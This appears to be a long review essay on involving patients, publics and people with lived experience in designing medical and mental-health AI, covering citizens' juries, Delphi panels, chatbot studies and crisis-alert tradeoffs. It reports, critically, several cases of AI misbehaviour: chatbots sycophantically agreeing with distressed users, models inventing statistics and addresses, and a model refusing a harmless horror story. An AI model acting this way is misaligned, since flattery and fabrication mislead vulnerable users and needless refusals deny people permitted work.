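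In a written parliamentary answer in April 2025, Ireland's health minister promised that the recommendations would "help inform" a national strategy (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Richard Greene of the Irish health service told the Medical Independent (2025) that a "human in the loop" would be the overwhelming principle, and that the jury had specifically asked for this.

When the strategy came out, the minister stressed mandatory human oversight. The Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy* mentions neither the jury nor a new regulator or commissioner. It relies on European law and on guidance from the existing health quality authority, HIQA, which opened its *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for public consultation in January 2026. The jury may have strengthened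 the case for human oversight, but the EU's AI Act already requires it for high-risk systems. A new regulator would have been better evidence of the jury's influence, because the government wasn't already committed to creating one.

Human oversight is also hard to combine with what the British jurors chose. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, by Frost, Aquino and colleagues, found that Australians in a later set of discussion groups didn't support AI that takes decisions away from health professionals or reduces patients' contact with doctors. To satisfy both groups, a doctor would have to supervise a system that is more accurate than she is and doesn't explain its decisions.

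One British juror worried that if a machine is nearly always right, doctors would follow it even when it is wrong. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the system is right in about 77% of those. If the doctor always overrules the system, accuracy falls to 85%. If she never does, her supervision adds nothing.

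"A human in the loop" needs specifying as much as any other value. A doctor can contribute information the system lacks, such as that the patient moved during the scan. She can also tell the patient the result and answer questions, which the British jurors considered part of her job even when a machine had matched the kidney to a patient. A rule that names these tasks would be more useful than one that only requires her to approve the result.

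### Consensus between patients and experts

The Australian jury recommended, though not unanimously, that developers train medical AI on data that represents Australia's diversity. One juror objected to making mixed datasets compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority better. A jury has little time to settle technical points like this. Health researchers often give them to a Delphi panel, a larger group that includes specialists and votes in several rounds.

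STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, used a Delphi process to develop recommendations that it published in December 2024. In a Delphi process, participants vote and comment on each item, see how the group voted, and vote again on revised wording. The organisers drew up candidate items from a literature review and a survey. Over three online rounds and a final meeting, 194 people from 25 countries considered 32 items. The voters included patients and members of the public as well as clinicians, researchers and others who work with health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way, for example through interviews or a public consultation.

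The result was 29 recommendations. Some are that people who compile a dataset should document who is in it, who is missing and any known limitations. Others are that people who use the data should check whether a system works worse for some groups. This largely answers the juror's objection, because a dataset made up entirely of people from one minority can be acceptable if its documentation makes this clear. But documenting who is missing doesn't add them to the data, so the recommendations fall short of what the jury asked for.

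The vote total in a Delphi process can hide how patients voted. If 20 of 194 voters were patients and an item needed 80% support, it could pass with about 90% even if every patient voted against it. Readers would need a separate count of patients' votes, and the wording of each item before and after patients commented, to find out what patients changed. Publishing both would take a Delphi project very little extra work.

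### One value, three rules

The British votes suggest that a value such as autonomy, meaning patients' control over their own care, can require different behaviour in different medical uses.

In diagnosis, autonomy depends on accuracy, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis can't make a sensible choice of treatment. A reasonable rule would be to use the most accurate system and have a doctor explain the options.

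In triage and organ allocation, a decision about one patient affects others. If one patient gets a kidney that fails, someone else has missed the chance to receive it, and a patient who moves herself up the queue moves others down. Respect for autonomy can therefore mean publishing the criteria and letting anyone ask for a review, but it can't mean letting patients choose their place. One British juror thought the most accurate system was the fairest for kidneys because it went by "organ suitability alone".

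In self-management, people look after their own health between appointments and can ignore an app's suggestions. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 people who had used health apps. Many liked the idea of an app making them more aware of their health. But one disliked getting "too many orders" and said an app telling them what to do made them feel like a robot. Others wanted AI to supplement their own efforts rather than take over. Participants also had views on what data an app should collect and what companies might later do with it.

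In 2022 interviews for a study of well-being apps at work, Ryan and colleagues found that an app's advice had to seem reasonable to users but didn't necessarily have to be explainable. This is surprising if people want explanations when they can act on them, but an explanation may matter less to someone who can simply ignore the advice. Not everyone wanted control either, and some spoke of "blind trust" in such apps. The study is poor evidence about older people with serious illnesses, because it concerned well-being at work and the participants who gave their age were all between 20 and 36.

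The health app and the lung-disease app both sometimes offer options and sometimes do triage. On an ordinary night, the health app might suggest three ways for the woman to sleep better and let her choose. Once the chance of an emergency passes the threshold, it is doing triage, and "you may wish to consider seeing a doctor" would be dangerously weak. Designers who ask people whether they like directive advice should therefore ask about both situations, since someone who resents being told when to go to bed may well want to be told what to do in an emergency.

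### When patients and institutions disagree

Patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers can all want a system to be "safe" and still disagree about its settings. The patient mainly fears a missed emergency. The doctor wants advice she can defend if something goes wrong. The hospital has to consider how many visits its staff can handle. An insurer may want fewer expensive tests, or may want the data to set premiums.

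The Australian jurors worried about rising insurance premiums, and about commercial owners who might restrict access to information. One principle proposed in their discussions was to keep health AI completely separate from the insurance industry, but none of the 15 recommendations mentions insurers. The jurors' reasons for favouring open-source software include the view that the public should own the technology, but the recommendation only asks the health system to "encourage and consider" such software. Carter and colleagues don't explain these differences, which may be partly due to lack of time. Anyone who read only the recommendations would miss how much some jurors distrusted private companies.

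No single body resolves such conflicts. A regulator decides whether a company may sell the product, and a hospital decides whether to buy it and often where to set the threshold. An insurer or public funder decides whether to pay for it, and a doctor decides whether to follow its advice. The patient can refuse the resulting treatment, but by then the others have made most of the decisions, and she may never learn that a program put her scan last in the queue.

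Clinicians have a strong claim to lead on some questions about medical AI. In SoR's *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), three British professional bodies in medical imaging and radiotherapy argue that expert clinicians must lead. Clinicians are the right people to judge whether a program overlooks small fractures. But the patients who have the scans should help decide how many needless scans are worth one fracture found early, because that isn't a question of expertise in reading scans.

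### What a jury's verdict can bind

A citizens' jury on medical AI has no legal power, so its influence depends on who has agreed to consider its findings. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to fund the juries in Manchester and Coventry. It then used their findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. Under this guidance, organisations should consider the context in which they use AI, which fits the jurors' votes well. The Australian jury addressed so many bodies, from training colleges to health departments, that each could reasonably leave the work to another.

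A jury also can't decide whether a system works. The British jurors preferred the unexplained system on the assumption that it was more accurate than experts. If a hospital trial finds that it misses more strokes than the staff do, the 31 votes for it are no reason to keep it. A health service should record the verdict as saying that patients can do without an explanation if the system is in fact more accurate than experts.

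Regulators set further limits. Australia's medical regulator already checks some of what the jury asked for, such as the data behind a product. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), it also holds that a general-purpose AI system may count as a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. Developers must then either prevent such use or show that it is safe, even if a jury likes the product.

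A jury can still choose a threshold within those limits. Suppose a regulator requires the health app to catch at least 95% of emergencies, and tests show that any threshold up to 8% achieves this. A jury that wants 12% will have to give way. But if it wants 3%, because its members would accept many more needless visits to avoid a missed emergency, its choice is consistent with both the regulation and the test results. If the clinic says it doesn't have enough doctors, the health service has to find the money or explain publicly why it chose a higher threshold.

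Williams and colleagues propose requiring developers of medical AI to show regulators which values a system is meant to follow, how they trained it to do so and how they monitor it in use. They argue that clinicians, regulators and users can't challenge values that nobody has written down. Under this rule, which is still only a proposal, the jury's 3% and its reasons could go into the documents the regulator examines, and the company would have to justify any other figure.

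## Mental health: designing with people who have lived experience

Someone who tells a design workshop that she has heard voices or tried to kill herself may have more to lose than someone who describes her lung disease, because an employer, an insurer or a family court could later use what she said against her. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a woman who feared that such information could "ruin a person's life and reputation" if it got into the wrong hands.

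Hospitals have also detained or forcibly medicated some of the people whose experience would be most useful. A designer may see an app's alerts to professionals as a safety feature, while these people may see them as something they need protection from.

It is also hard to tell whether an answer has helped. Suppose the sleepless woman tells an app that she has never felt better, and it replies that it is delighted for her. She would probably rate the answer highly, although it does nothing to slow her down. Purohit and Heuer (2026) worry in *A Conditional Companion* that language models accept whatever a user says, without challenging it as a therapist would. They also think a chatbot that is always ready to help an anxious person analyse her thoughts could entangle her further in them. People's stated preferences are therefore weaker evidence here than in most other uses of AI.

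### Protecting the people who take part

To reduce the risk to participants, Yoo and colleagues gave them written scenarios so that they didn't have to describe their own worst moments to a chatbot. Before the interviews, the researchers tested the chatbot with many versions of the likely questions to check for harmful answers. The first author, who has lived with chronic mental health conditions and had done more than 100 such interviews, led or watched the sessions. The consent form listed crisis lines. When one participant became agitated while talking about relatives, the interviewer paused, asked whether they wanted to go on and reminded them where to find support.

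For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked with a New Jersey organisation whose staff have had mental health or addiction problems. They held separate workshops for these staff, called peer specialists, and for the people who use the service, so that each group could speak freely. Participants discussed comic strips about two fictional characters, which let them point out risks without telling their own stories.

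Purohit and Heuer's interviewees could skip questions or stop at any time, but they would then receive only part of their payment. Full payment would be safer, because partial payment gives someone short of money a reason to continue an upsetting interview. Researchers should also explain at the start when they would break confidentiality, because someone who has been detained before may want to know this before she mentions a suicidal thought.

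Safeguards can also leave gaps in the evidence. Yoo and colleagues left out crisis scenarios, and Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, partly because losing touch with reality might make their answers less reliable. Both decisions are understandable, but the second would exclude the sleepless woman even after she recovered. Researchers could instead interview her while she is well, with her sister present if she likes, and agree beforehand on what would end the interview.

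### The Zenny study

To find out what people with depression want from a chatbot, Yoo and colleagues built one called Zenny, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used it as a technology probe, a working system that researchers give people to learn how they would use it. Researchers usually let people use a probe in their everyday lives, but the team thought this too risky for people with depression, so participants used Zenny only during a video interview of about an hour.

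The scenarios came from earlier focus groups, in which people with depression had described 50 ways of managing it themselves. Yoo and colleagues chose four that seemed suitable for a chatbot:

- setting small, realistic goals
- telling a trusted person about the depression
- leaving the house regularly
- finding a new therapist when therapy has stalled

The 17 participants were adults in the United States who had a clinician's diagnosis of major depression and had used a chatbot more than once. They read the scenarios in random order, skipped any that didn't fit their lives, and had time for two to four. Nine also asked Zenny a question of their own, and three of these questions were about medication. The researchers then looked for values in the interviews, their notes and the chats.

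They identified five. The first was informational support, meaning clear advice that people could act on. Participants generally liked Zenny's advice, but some of it didn't suit them. Zenny told one person to stay active, although she has fibromyalgia, which limits how much she can move. Another participant, who has borderline personality disorder, remembered asking ChatGPT how many people with the disorder die by suicide. It answered about 80%, which is far too high, and she suspected that it had confused deaths with attempts.

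The second value was emotional support. One participant compared Zenny to "having a peer support person in your pocket", and another liked not worrying about being judged. But participants also said Zenny couldn't replace people. One pointed out that depression is partly a feeling of isolation, so it matters that a friend who hears about it worries.

The next two values, personalisation and privacy, conflicted. Participants wanted Zenny to ask about their circumstances before giving advice, and one got better suggestions after telling it to ask about his hobbies. But seven of the 17 had significant concerns about what might happen to their data. Some already tried to protect themselves by searching in a private browser window, or by asking for "depression coping skills" without saying they were depressed. Yoo and colleagues doubt that this works, because a system could infer the depression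 from the questions.

The last value was crisis management. The researchers then asked how a chatbot could threaten each value, and proposed remedies.

| Value | Possible harms | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Wrong information; advice that ignores the user's circumstances | Warn about errors; ask follow-up questions |
| Emotional support | Reliance on the chatbot that increases isolation; empathy that feels hollow | Encourage contact with other people; explain the chatbot's limits |
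| Personalisation | Users reveal more sensitive information | Let users control what the chatbot stores and uses |
| Privacy | Users don't know how much the chatbot infers about them | Explain the inferences and let users opt out |
| Crisis management | People rely on the chatbot in an emergency; it has no crisis functions; nobody oversees it | State its limits; direct people to crisis services; create public oversight |

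The table helps designers because it connects each harm to something users care about. But the last row has the least evidence, because the study had no crisis scenarios and none of its three main themes is about crises. The researchers also haven't tested the remedies. The sleepless woman doesn't think she is having a crisis, so a notice that the chatbot can't handle one wouldn't help her.

Yoo and colleagues say that people with depression value autonomy, but they left it out of the five values because they wanted values specific to using a chatbot. The list therefore has no obvious place for a user's objection to a chatbot sending help she has refused. Most people would probably support "crisis management" in general, but they may disagree about who can override whom, which a designer has to decide.

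### Enthusiastic users and worried experts

Participants described Zenny as surprising, better than expected and even "shockingly helpful". Yoo and colleagues found the contrast with earlier research striking, because that research is full of warnings. They were also hesitant to endorse the technology and worry, for example, that insurers could use such chatbots to disadvantage people with mental health conditions.

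Some of this contrast comes from the study's design. All participants already used chatbots, and Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people who don't want to tell an AI about their mental health. Participants also encountered a chatbot that the researchers had checked beforehand, in scenarios chosen to be safe, with a sympathetic interviewer on the call.

Even a perfectly representative group would have trouble finding certain harms. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Participants rarely mentioned bias, though experts often warn about it. A user sees only the answers to her own questions, so she can't tell whether someone of another race would have got better ones. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, 17 people who have four conversations each have only about a 7% chance of seeing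 one.

Users may also fail to recognise errors. None of Purohit and Heuer's 20 interviewees mentioned invented or false information, although all of them used language models for mental health support and 16 did so at least once a day. One considered ChatGPT a friend because "it'll never lie to me". Purohit and Heuer think there had probably been some errors.

Users can find harms that an expert might miss. An expert who read "stay active" without knowing about the fibromyalgia would probably have approved it. People with lived experience are the best judges of whether advice is usable, whether a phrase is insulting and what would make them close the app. Developers need other methods for the rest, such as automated tests for rare failures, comparisons between groups of users for bias, and follow-up over several months for dependence. They would need these methods even if all 17 participants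 had loved Zenny.

The enthusiasm is also evidence that people aren't getting enough help. Purohit and Heuer cite UK figures showing that half of people wait at least 45 days between referral and their second contact with mental health services, and one in ten at least 251 days. Someone who has waited four months may sensibly prefer a flawed chatbot to nothing. That preference is a reason for the health service to shorten the wait, which the chatbot's developer can't do.

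### Peer specialists, chatbot users and people with psychosis

What people accept from an AI system seems to depend on their alternatives. Peng and colleagues' participants had regular contact with a person who had been through similar problems. Purohit and Heuer interviewed British adults with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, many of whom turned to ChatGPT because nobody else was available. Just, Van der Eycken and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration and co-design between research experts and experts with lived experience*, describe their project TRUSTING, which is developing an AI system that analyses the language of people with psychosis to estimate their risk of relapse.

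| | Who took part | What they accepted | What they refused | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 16 peer specialists and 10 service users | Help with notes, forms and finding services | AI that replaces a peer's judgement, uses clinical labels or calls the police | Proposals for a planned system |
| Purohit and Heuer | 20 people who used language models for support | Help with everyday worries and intrusive thoughts; company | AI as the main help in a crisis, after trauma or in complex social situations | Proposals for existing chatbots |
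| Just and colleagues | A user advisory board and people who answered surveys | Not reported | Not reported | A co-designed app for collecting data; individual changes not reported |

The peer specialists liked the idea of a program that could turn an hour of scattered notes into a short summary, or explain in plain language who qualifies for a benefit. They worried most that it would have no information about their clients' lives. Advice to sleep eight hours is useless to someone who doesn't know where she will spend the night. One specialist had asked a language model about a housing authority and received two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist, and a dead phone number.

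Participants also thought that a service user would blame the specialist for such mistakes. People listen to a peer specialist because they trust her and she has been through something similar, not because she has a medical title. Participants therefore suggested that specialists consult the AI between meetings, put any suggestion in their own words and let each service user decide whether to involve the AI at all. They objected to words like "patient", which they felt turned a relationship between equals into a clinical one.

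Purohit and Heuer's interviewees often valued not having another person involved. One found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a chatbot than with a doctor. Another asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying, because he didn't want to burden his father, who had cancer. The interviewees wanted shorter answers and control over what the chatbot remembers, and some also wanted a way to share conversations with their therapist. They wanted better safeguards and opposed a ban.

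They were confident that they would go to a human in a crisis, but they were mostly speaking hypothetically. All of them had also had therapy, so they knew what to expect from it. One thought that nobody without that experience should consult ChatGPT. Purohit and Heuer argue convincingly that society can't expect someone who needs help to judge whether their problem is mild enough for a chatbot. The sleepless woman, for example, would rate her own problem as mild.

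TRUSTING matters because it concerns people whom the British study excluded. GAMIAN-Europe, an alliance of patients' advocacy organisations, set up an advisory board of users that commented on the technology throughout its development. This gives people with lived experience more opportunity to influence a system than a single interview does. But Just and colleagues' conference abstract doesn't report how many people were on the board, what they objected to or what the developers changed, so it is evidence that users were consulted, but not that the consultation affected the technology.

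A relapse detector raises questions that accuracy figures can't settle but such a board would be well placed to answer. Suppose 100 people use it for a week and two are about to relapse. If it flags both of them and 10 of the others, 10 of its 12 alarms are false. If a user already fears that people are watching her, a message that her speech has changed could frighten her. The board might want the alarm to go to her first, or to a nurse she knows, or want her to be able to pause the recording without explaining why.

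### Who finds out about a crisis

Suppose someone tells the health app that she is thinking of killing herself. The developer has to decide beforehand what the app does next, and the main options differ in who finds out.

| What the app does | Who finds out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the number of a crisis line | Nobody, unless she calls | She may not call |
| Asks whether she is safe and offers to connect her to a person | Someone she has agreed to talk to | She may say no |
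| Contacts someone she named while she was well | That person | She may have fallen out with them, or cancel the arrangement while ill |
| Alerts the emergency services | Police or ambulance staff | False alarms, and people may stop confiding in the app |

A peer specialist in Peng and colleagues' study believed that some chat systems automatically call the police because their owners fear being held responsible. The study doesn't document such a system, but the specialist's objection is reasonable whether or not one exists. A police visit can endanger a person in distress, and the developer's wish to avoid blame is a poor reason to take that risk. The specialist preferred mobile teams that send a peer together with a clinician and a psychiatrist. Before a team is sent, whoever responds should ask whether the person is safe and how immediate the danger is.

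Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people use the app in a week and 20 of them are in immediate danger. The app recognises 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. If it alerts the emergency services whenever it flags someone, they visit about 118 people, about 100 of them needlessly. If it first asks people whether they want help, those 100 only have to answer an unnecessary question, which is a much smaller harm. But if only half of the 18 accept, the other nine go without help.

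On these figures, automatic alerts reach twice as many people in danger, provided that everyone goes on confiding in the app. If a is the share who would accept help when asked, and s is the share who would stop confiding because of the alerts, automatic alerts reach more people only when

1 − s > a

With a at 50%, the alerts lose their advantage once more than half of the people in danger stop telling the app how they feel. None of these studies measured a or s. A developer could estimate a from its own records, but s is harder to estimate because people who say nothing leave no record. A good start would be to ask people who have experienced forced treatment, since they may be the first to go silent. The formula also counts a police visit as help, although a visit won't help some people.

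Asking for consent first seems the best default. The evidence from interviews is thin but fits this. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees found it very helpful when ChatGPT told her to call her doctor, while one of Yoo and colleagues' participants was so annoyed by pop-ups offering help that she hid her searches. It is hard to avoid an exception for someone who says she has taken an overdose and then stops answering, because she could die while the app waits for her consent. The app should explain this exception to users before they start, in words a frightened person would understand.

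An arrangement made in advance would suit the sleepless woman better than the other options, because she would probably refuse help during an episode. While well, she could allow the app to message her sister if she tells it she has gone several nights without sleep. She could also require three days' notice to cancel this permission. Someone whose family once had her committed might never want such an arrangement, and nobody should have to accept one.

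Privacy protections also limit what the app can detect. A peer specialist in Peng and colleagues' study suggested offering two versions, one that stores conversations and a less effective one that doesn't. The second couldn't detect that this was the woman's fourth night without sleep unless she mentioned it. Participants also suggested compromises, such as storing records under a number instead of a name, letting only one specialist see them and deleting them after a while. One service user was comfortable with a short retention period but thought more than a year was too long. Deleting records after a month would still let the app compare this week with last week.

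### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the public choose the objectives for a language model and that mental health experts write the rules it follows to achieve them. Members of the public know what they want to happen to a person in distress, but they may be wrong about which answer would bring it about.

Konya and colleagues developed objectives for how a chatbot should respond to three kinds of mental health question: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans first took part in a collective dialogue on the good and bad outcomes a chatbot might cause and the values it should respect. They submitted more than 1,000 statements, and about ten people voted on each. GPT-4 then combined the statements that had enough support across different groups into draft objectives,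 which seven mental health experts revised.

Another 300 or so people voted on the result. An objective passed if more than 75% of all voters supported it, and more than 66% of the group that liked it least. One objective for high-risk situations was that "the user avoids impulsive actions". Support for each complete set of objectives was between 96% and 98%. An earlier process that asked the public to approve a policy on mental health answers reached only 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on the means of achieving them. That is plausible, but objectives are also vaguer, and hardly anyone would oppose one such as avoiding impulsive actions.

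The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question, using GPT-4 to draft some of them. For every rule and objective, several experts judged whether following the rule would help, hurt or make no difference. The rule's weight is the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. If five of seven experts think a rule helps with an objective and one thinks it hurts, it gets 4/7, or about 0.57, for that objective. The actual weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35.

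To score an answer, GPT-4o judges how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). If s₁ is the judgement on the first rule and w₁ is that rule's weight, and so on for n rules, the answer's score is

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Mental health experts separately judged how well 65 answers served the objectives. Their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores also separated good answers from bad ones with an AUC of 0.964, which means that a randomly chosen answer the experts approved of would score higher than one they didn't about 96% of the time. These are strong results for a simple method, though the 65 answers were spread over three kinds of question, so only a few were high-risk. Giving all the rules equal weight worked almost as well, with a correlation of 0.833.

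The formula has the same weakness as the weighted sum for the lung-disease app, because a compassionate tone can offset a dangerous omission in the score. Suppose three rules have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An answer that shows compassion and gives practical detail, but breaks the third rule by not sending the user to a doctor, scores (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 0.5, which counts as good. Setting a separate minimum for the most important rules would prevent this.

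Two of the published rules for high-risk situations also show how the experts' wording could fail the sleepless woman. One requires advice detailed enough to use immediately, and its example is a relaxation exercise for insomnia. The other, meant to help users avoid impulsive actions, prohibits unsolicited advice on personal decisions. That makes sense when a distressed user hasn't asked whether to leave her partner, but it would also discourage the model from telling a woman in a manic episode to keep her savings out of a new business. The model might still send her to a doctor under a different rule, but someone who had lost money this way would probably have noticed the problem with the wording.

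The process didn't ensure that anyone with lived experience was involved. Participants could mention their own experiences, but the organisers selected them by gender, age and political party. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey. Support was at least 92% in every group the researchers checked, including groups defined by attitude to AI, so this imbalance matters less than it seems to. But the researchers didn't report support among people who had been suicidal or detained in hospital. The public also ranked its objectives, but these rankings didn't affect the scores, so nobody outside the research team decided how to balance compassion against preventing harm.

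### Principles from published articles

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, used a quicker method and wrote their principles without involving the public or patients. They derived four principles from what they call mental health guidelines, though the three sources they cite are review articles about language models in mental health. Under these principles, the model should recommend professional help for serious concerns, suggest evidence-based self-care, use empathetic language, and mention crisis resources such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

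Lyu and colleagues trained a small model with one billion parameters on these principles and another on vaguer ones, such as "promoting user well-being". Trained evaluators then compared the models' answers to 100 questions with ideal answers from health experts, giving each model answer five scores from 1 to 10, for a maximum of 50.

| Model | Total (of 50) | Consistency in critical situations (of 10) | Crisis resources (of 10) |
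|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no principles | 13.74 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Small model, vague principles | 18.29 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| Model three times as large, no principles | 19.92 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Small model, specific principles | 24.08 | 2.69 | 2.91 |

The specific principles clearly helped, and the small model did better than an untrained model three times its size. When the researchers made the principles on professional help and crisis resources vague again, the total fell to 19.45. But the best model still scored under 3 out of 10 on both crisis measures, although one of its four principles explicitly required it to provide crisis resources. The paper correctly reports that these scores improved by more than 150%, but that figure could easily mislead a clinic. Larger models would very probably do better, but this one wasn't safe for anyone in a crisis.

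A developer could combine the two approaches by training a model on rules made with Konya and colleagues' method and then testing it as Lyu and colleagues did. Konya and colleagues have detailed rules with public support, but they used the rules only to score answers, not to train a model. Lyu and colleagues did train a model, but on principles that leave the hardest questions open. For example, "Use professional help for serious mental health concerns" doesn't specify what counts as serious or what to do when the user refuses.

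Neither approach gave people with lived experience a defined role. Peng and colleagues' participants wanted to help train, test and regularly audit any system their organisation adopted. They could have told either team that some people stop listening when they hear a clinical term like "suicidal ideation". Experts who have never been spoken to in such language might well consider it good practice.

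### Consultation by AI companies

The largest AI companies now consult clinicians on these questions, and some also seek advice from people with lived experience. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that more than 170 clinicians had helped it, including by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a panel of professionals only has to settle disagreements about values.

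Anthropic wrote in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) that it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

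These improvements are large, but both companies tested their own products and compared models that differed in many other ways. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from consultation, let alone from people with lived experience. The figures also measure whether answers met a standard, not whether the people who received them were safer afterwards. A company could better estimate the effect of lived experience by training two versions of the same model, one on the clinicians' rules and one on those rules as amended by people with lived experience. Clinicians and people with lived experience could then rate the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

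## Whether participation changes the system

How much participation can change an AI system depends largely on what the organisers let participants decide. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four degrees of participation, from consultation to ownership.

| Degree | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, for instance by ranking options | Patients rank three thresholds the company has picked |
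| Include | Discuss options that someone else has defined | Patients debate those three thresholds with doctors |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Patients help to draft a rule for referrals, and the company decides whether to use it |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Patients choose the question and the witnesses, and the company must follow their decision |

A project can reach different degrees of participation on different questions, such as who takes part and what they may discuss. The British jurors who weighed accuracy against explanation debated for days, but they chose between three systems that the organisers had defined. The Americans who voted on principles for a language model wrote most of the statements themselves, but the researchers decided how to select and reword them. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.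 A patient may want to correct an app's advice without taking responsibility for the whole app.

To find out how much influence people get in practice, the team enlarged its 2021 review to 80 research papers. Most of the projects only consulted people:

- All 80 let participants influence the user interface.
- Eight let them influence the model itself, such as its objective or decision thresholds.
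- Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose.
- Eighteen met the same people more than once.
- Three involved members of the community from start to finish.
- None let them rule out AI.

The last figure partly reflects how the team chose the papers, since a project that participants had stopped is unlikely to have led to a paper about designing an AI system. That selection doesn't explain why so few projects let people discuss a threshold. In 74 of the 80, the project leaders also chose the participants.

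### What guidance recommends and what companies do

Companies have less freedom than researchers to hand over decisions, so they may do so even less often. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared company practice with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International but no companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one system each, and interviewed ten of them.

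Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommend involving people to give those affected more power over decisions. Only 11% of the survey respondents gave this as a reason for involving people. More wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

The two also differ on whom to involve. Of the respondents, 28% said their system affects the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affects people who don't use it, such as the nurse in the crowded waiting room, but only 11% had involved such people.

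Guidance recommends involving people early, but the most common methods in companies were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%). By the time there is a prototype to test, the developers have usually settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said that managers, or a customer's managers, had set the objective.

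Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the general public, because only about five respondents had involved the public. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from an online recruitment platform. The researchers suspect that people interested in involvement were more likely to answer the survey, in which case ordinary practice may be worse. The gaps are large enough that a moderately skewed sample is unlikely to explain them.

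### How input gets lost

The most common problem seems to be that input comes too late. Eight of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said they involved outsiders mainly in the later stages, when there was something to show them. In the public-sector projects in the 2021 review, for example, the law already required an AI tool before anyone asked the people affected.

Input may also be too abstract to implement. In *PARTICIPATE-AI*, Briggs, Conati and colleagues (2026) warn that citizens' values become trivial when developers translate them into technical requirements. This happened to the public principle against "scary" answers, which led a language model to refuse to write a horror story. Participants aren't solely to blame for vague input, since one of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that people can't discuss design choices until somebody explains what each would do. For example,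 a jury that has seen how many patients the app would refer at 3% and at 8% can ask for a specific percentage.

Even a precise recommendation achieves little if nobody has to answer it. The Irish government, for example, announced its national strategy without mentioning the regulator that the citizens' jury had asked for. International bodies have the same problem. According to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, participants at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 concluded that international AI governance has created places to talk but hasn't shown how people's input affects the results.

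Commercial aims can override input even when it is timely and clear. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees found significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, who the interviewee said cared only about the company's reputation ("when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit"). This is one employee's account of an unnamed company, but eight of the ten interviewees said that commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from stakeholders.

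Office politics, as well as money, is an obstacle inside a company. Seven of the ten interviewees said that findings could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about the product, and one explained that "people are managing egos and careers". The interviewee who reported the risks had also felt pressure to get the answers management wanted, so a company can lose input before anyone records it.

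Finally, a developer's product may run on another firm's model. Suppose patients decide that nobody should use their conversations about suicide to train AI. The developer of a health app can apply that decision to its own records, but if the app runs on another company's model, that company's terms govern how it may use the conversations it receives. Kallina and colleagues treat such cases as an open research question, and they don't document a recommendation that failed for this reason.

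The closest documented case concerns training data. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed a volunteer moderator of an online platform whose content companies use to train language models. The companies had never asked her, and she objected to this use of her work, but she could only accept it or leave a community she cared about.

### Who can act on what people say

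Ajmani and colleagues use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 of them, three each from among researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The researchers and developers often passed information and requests between the people affected and the project.

Brokers could achieve a lot in a small project. One researcher asked farmers what they needed before he built a model for them, then revised the model after they tried it. The farmers feared that AI would disrupt their way of working, so he asked agricultural advisers to mediate. He could act on what the farmers said because he was building the model himself.

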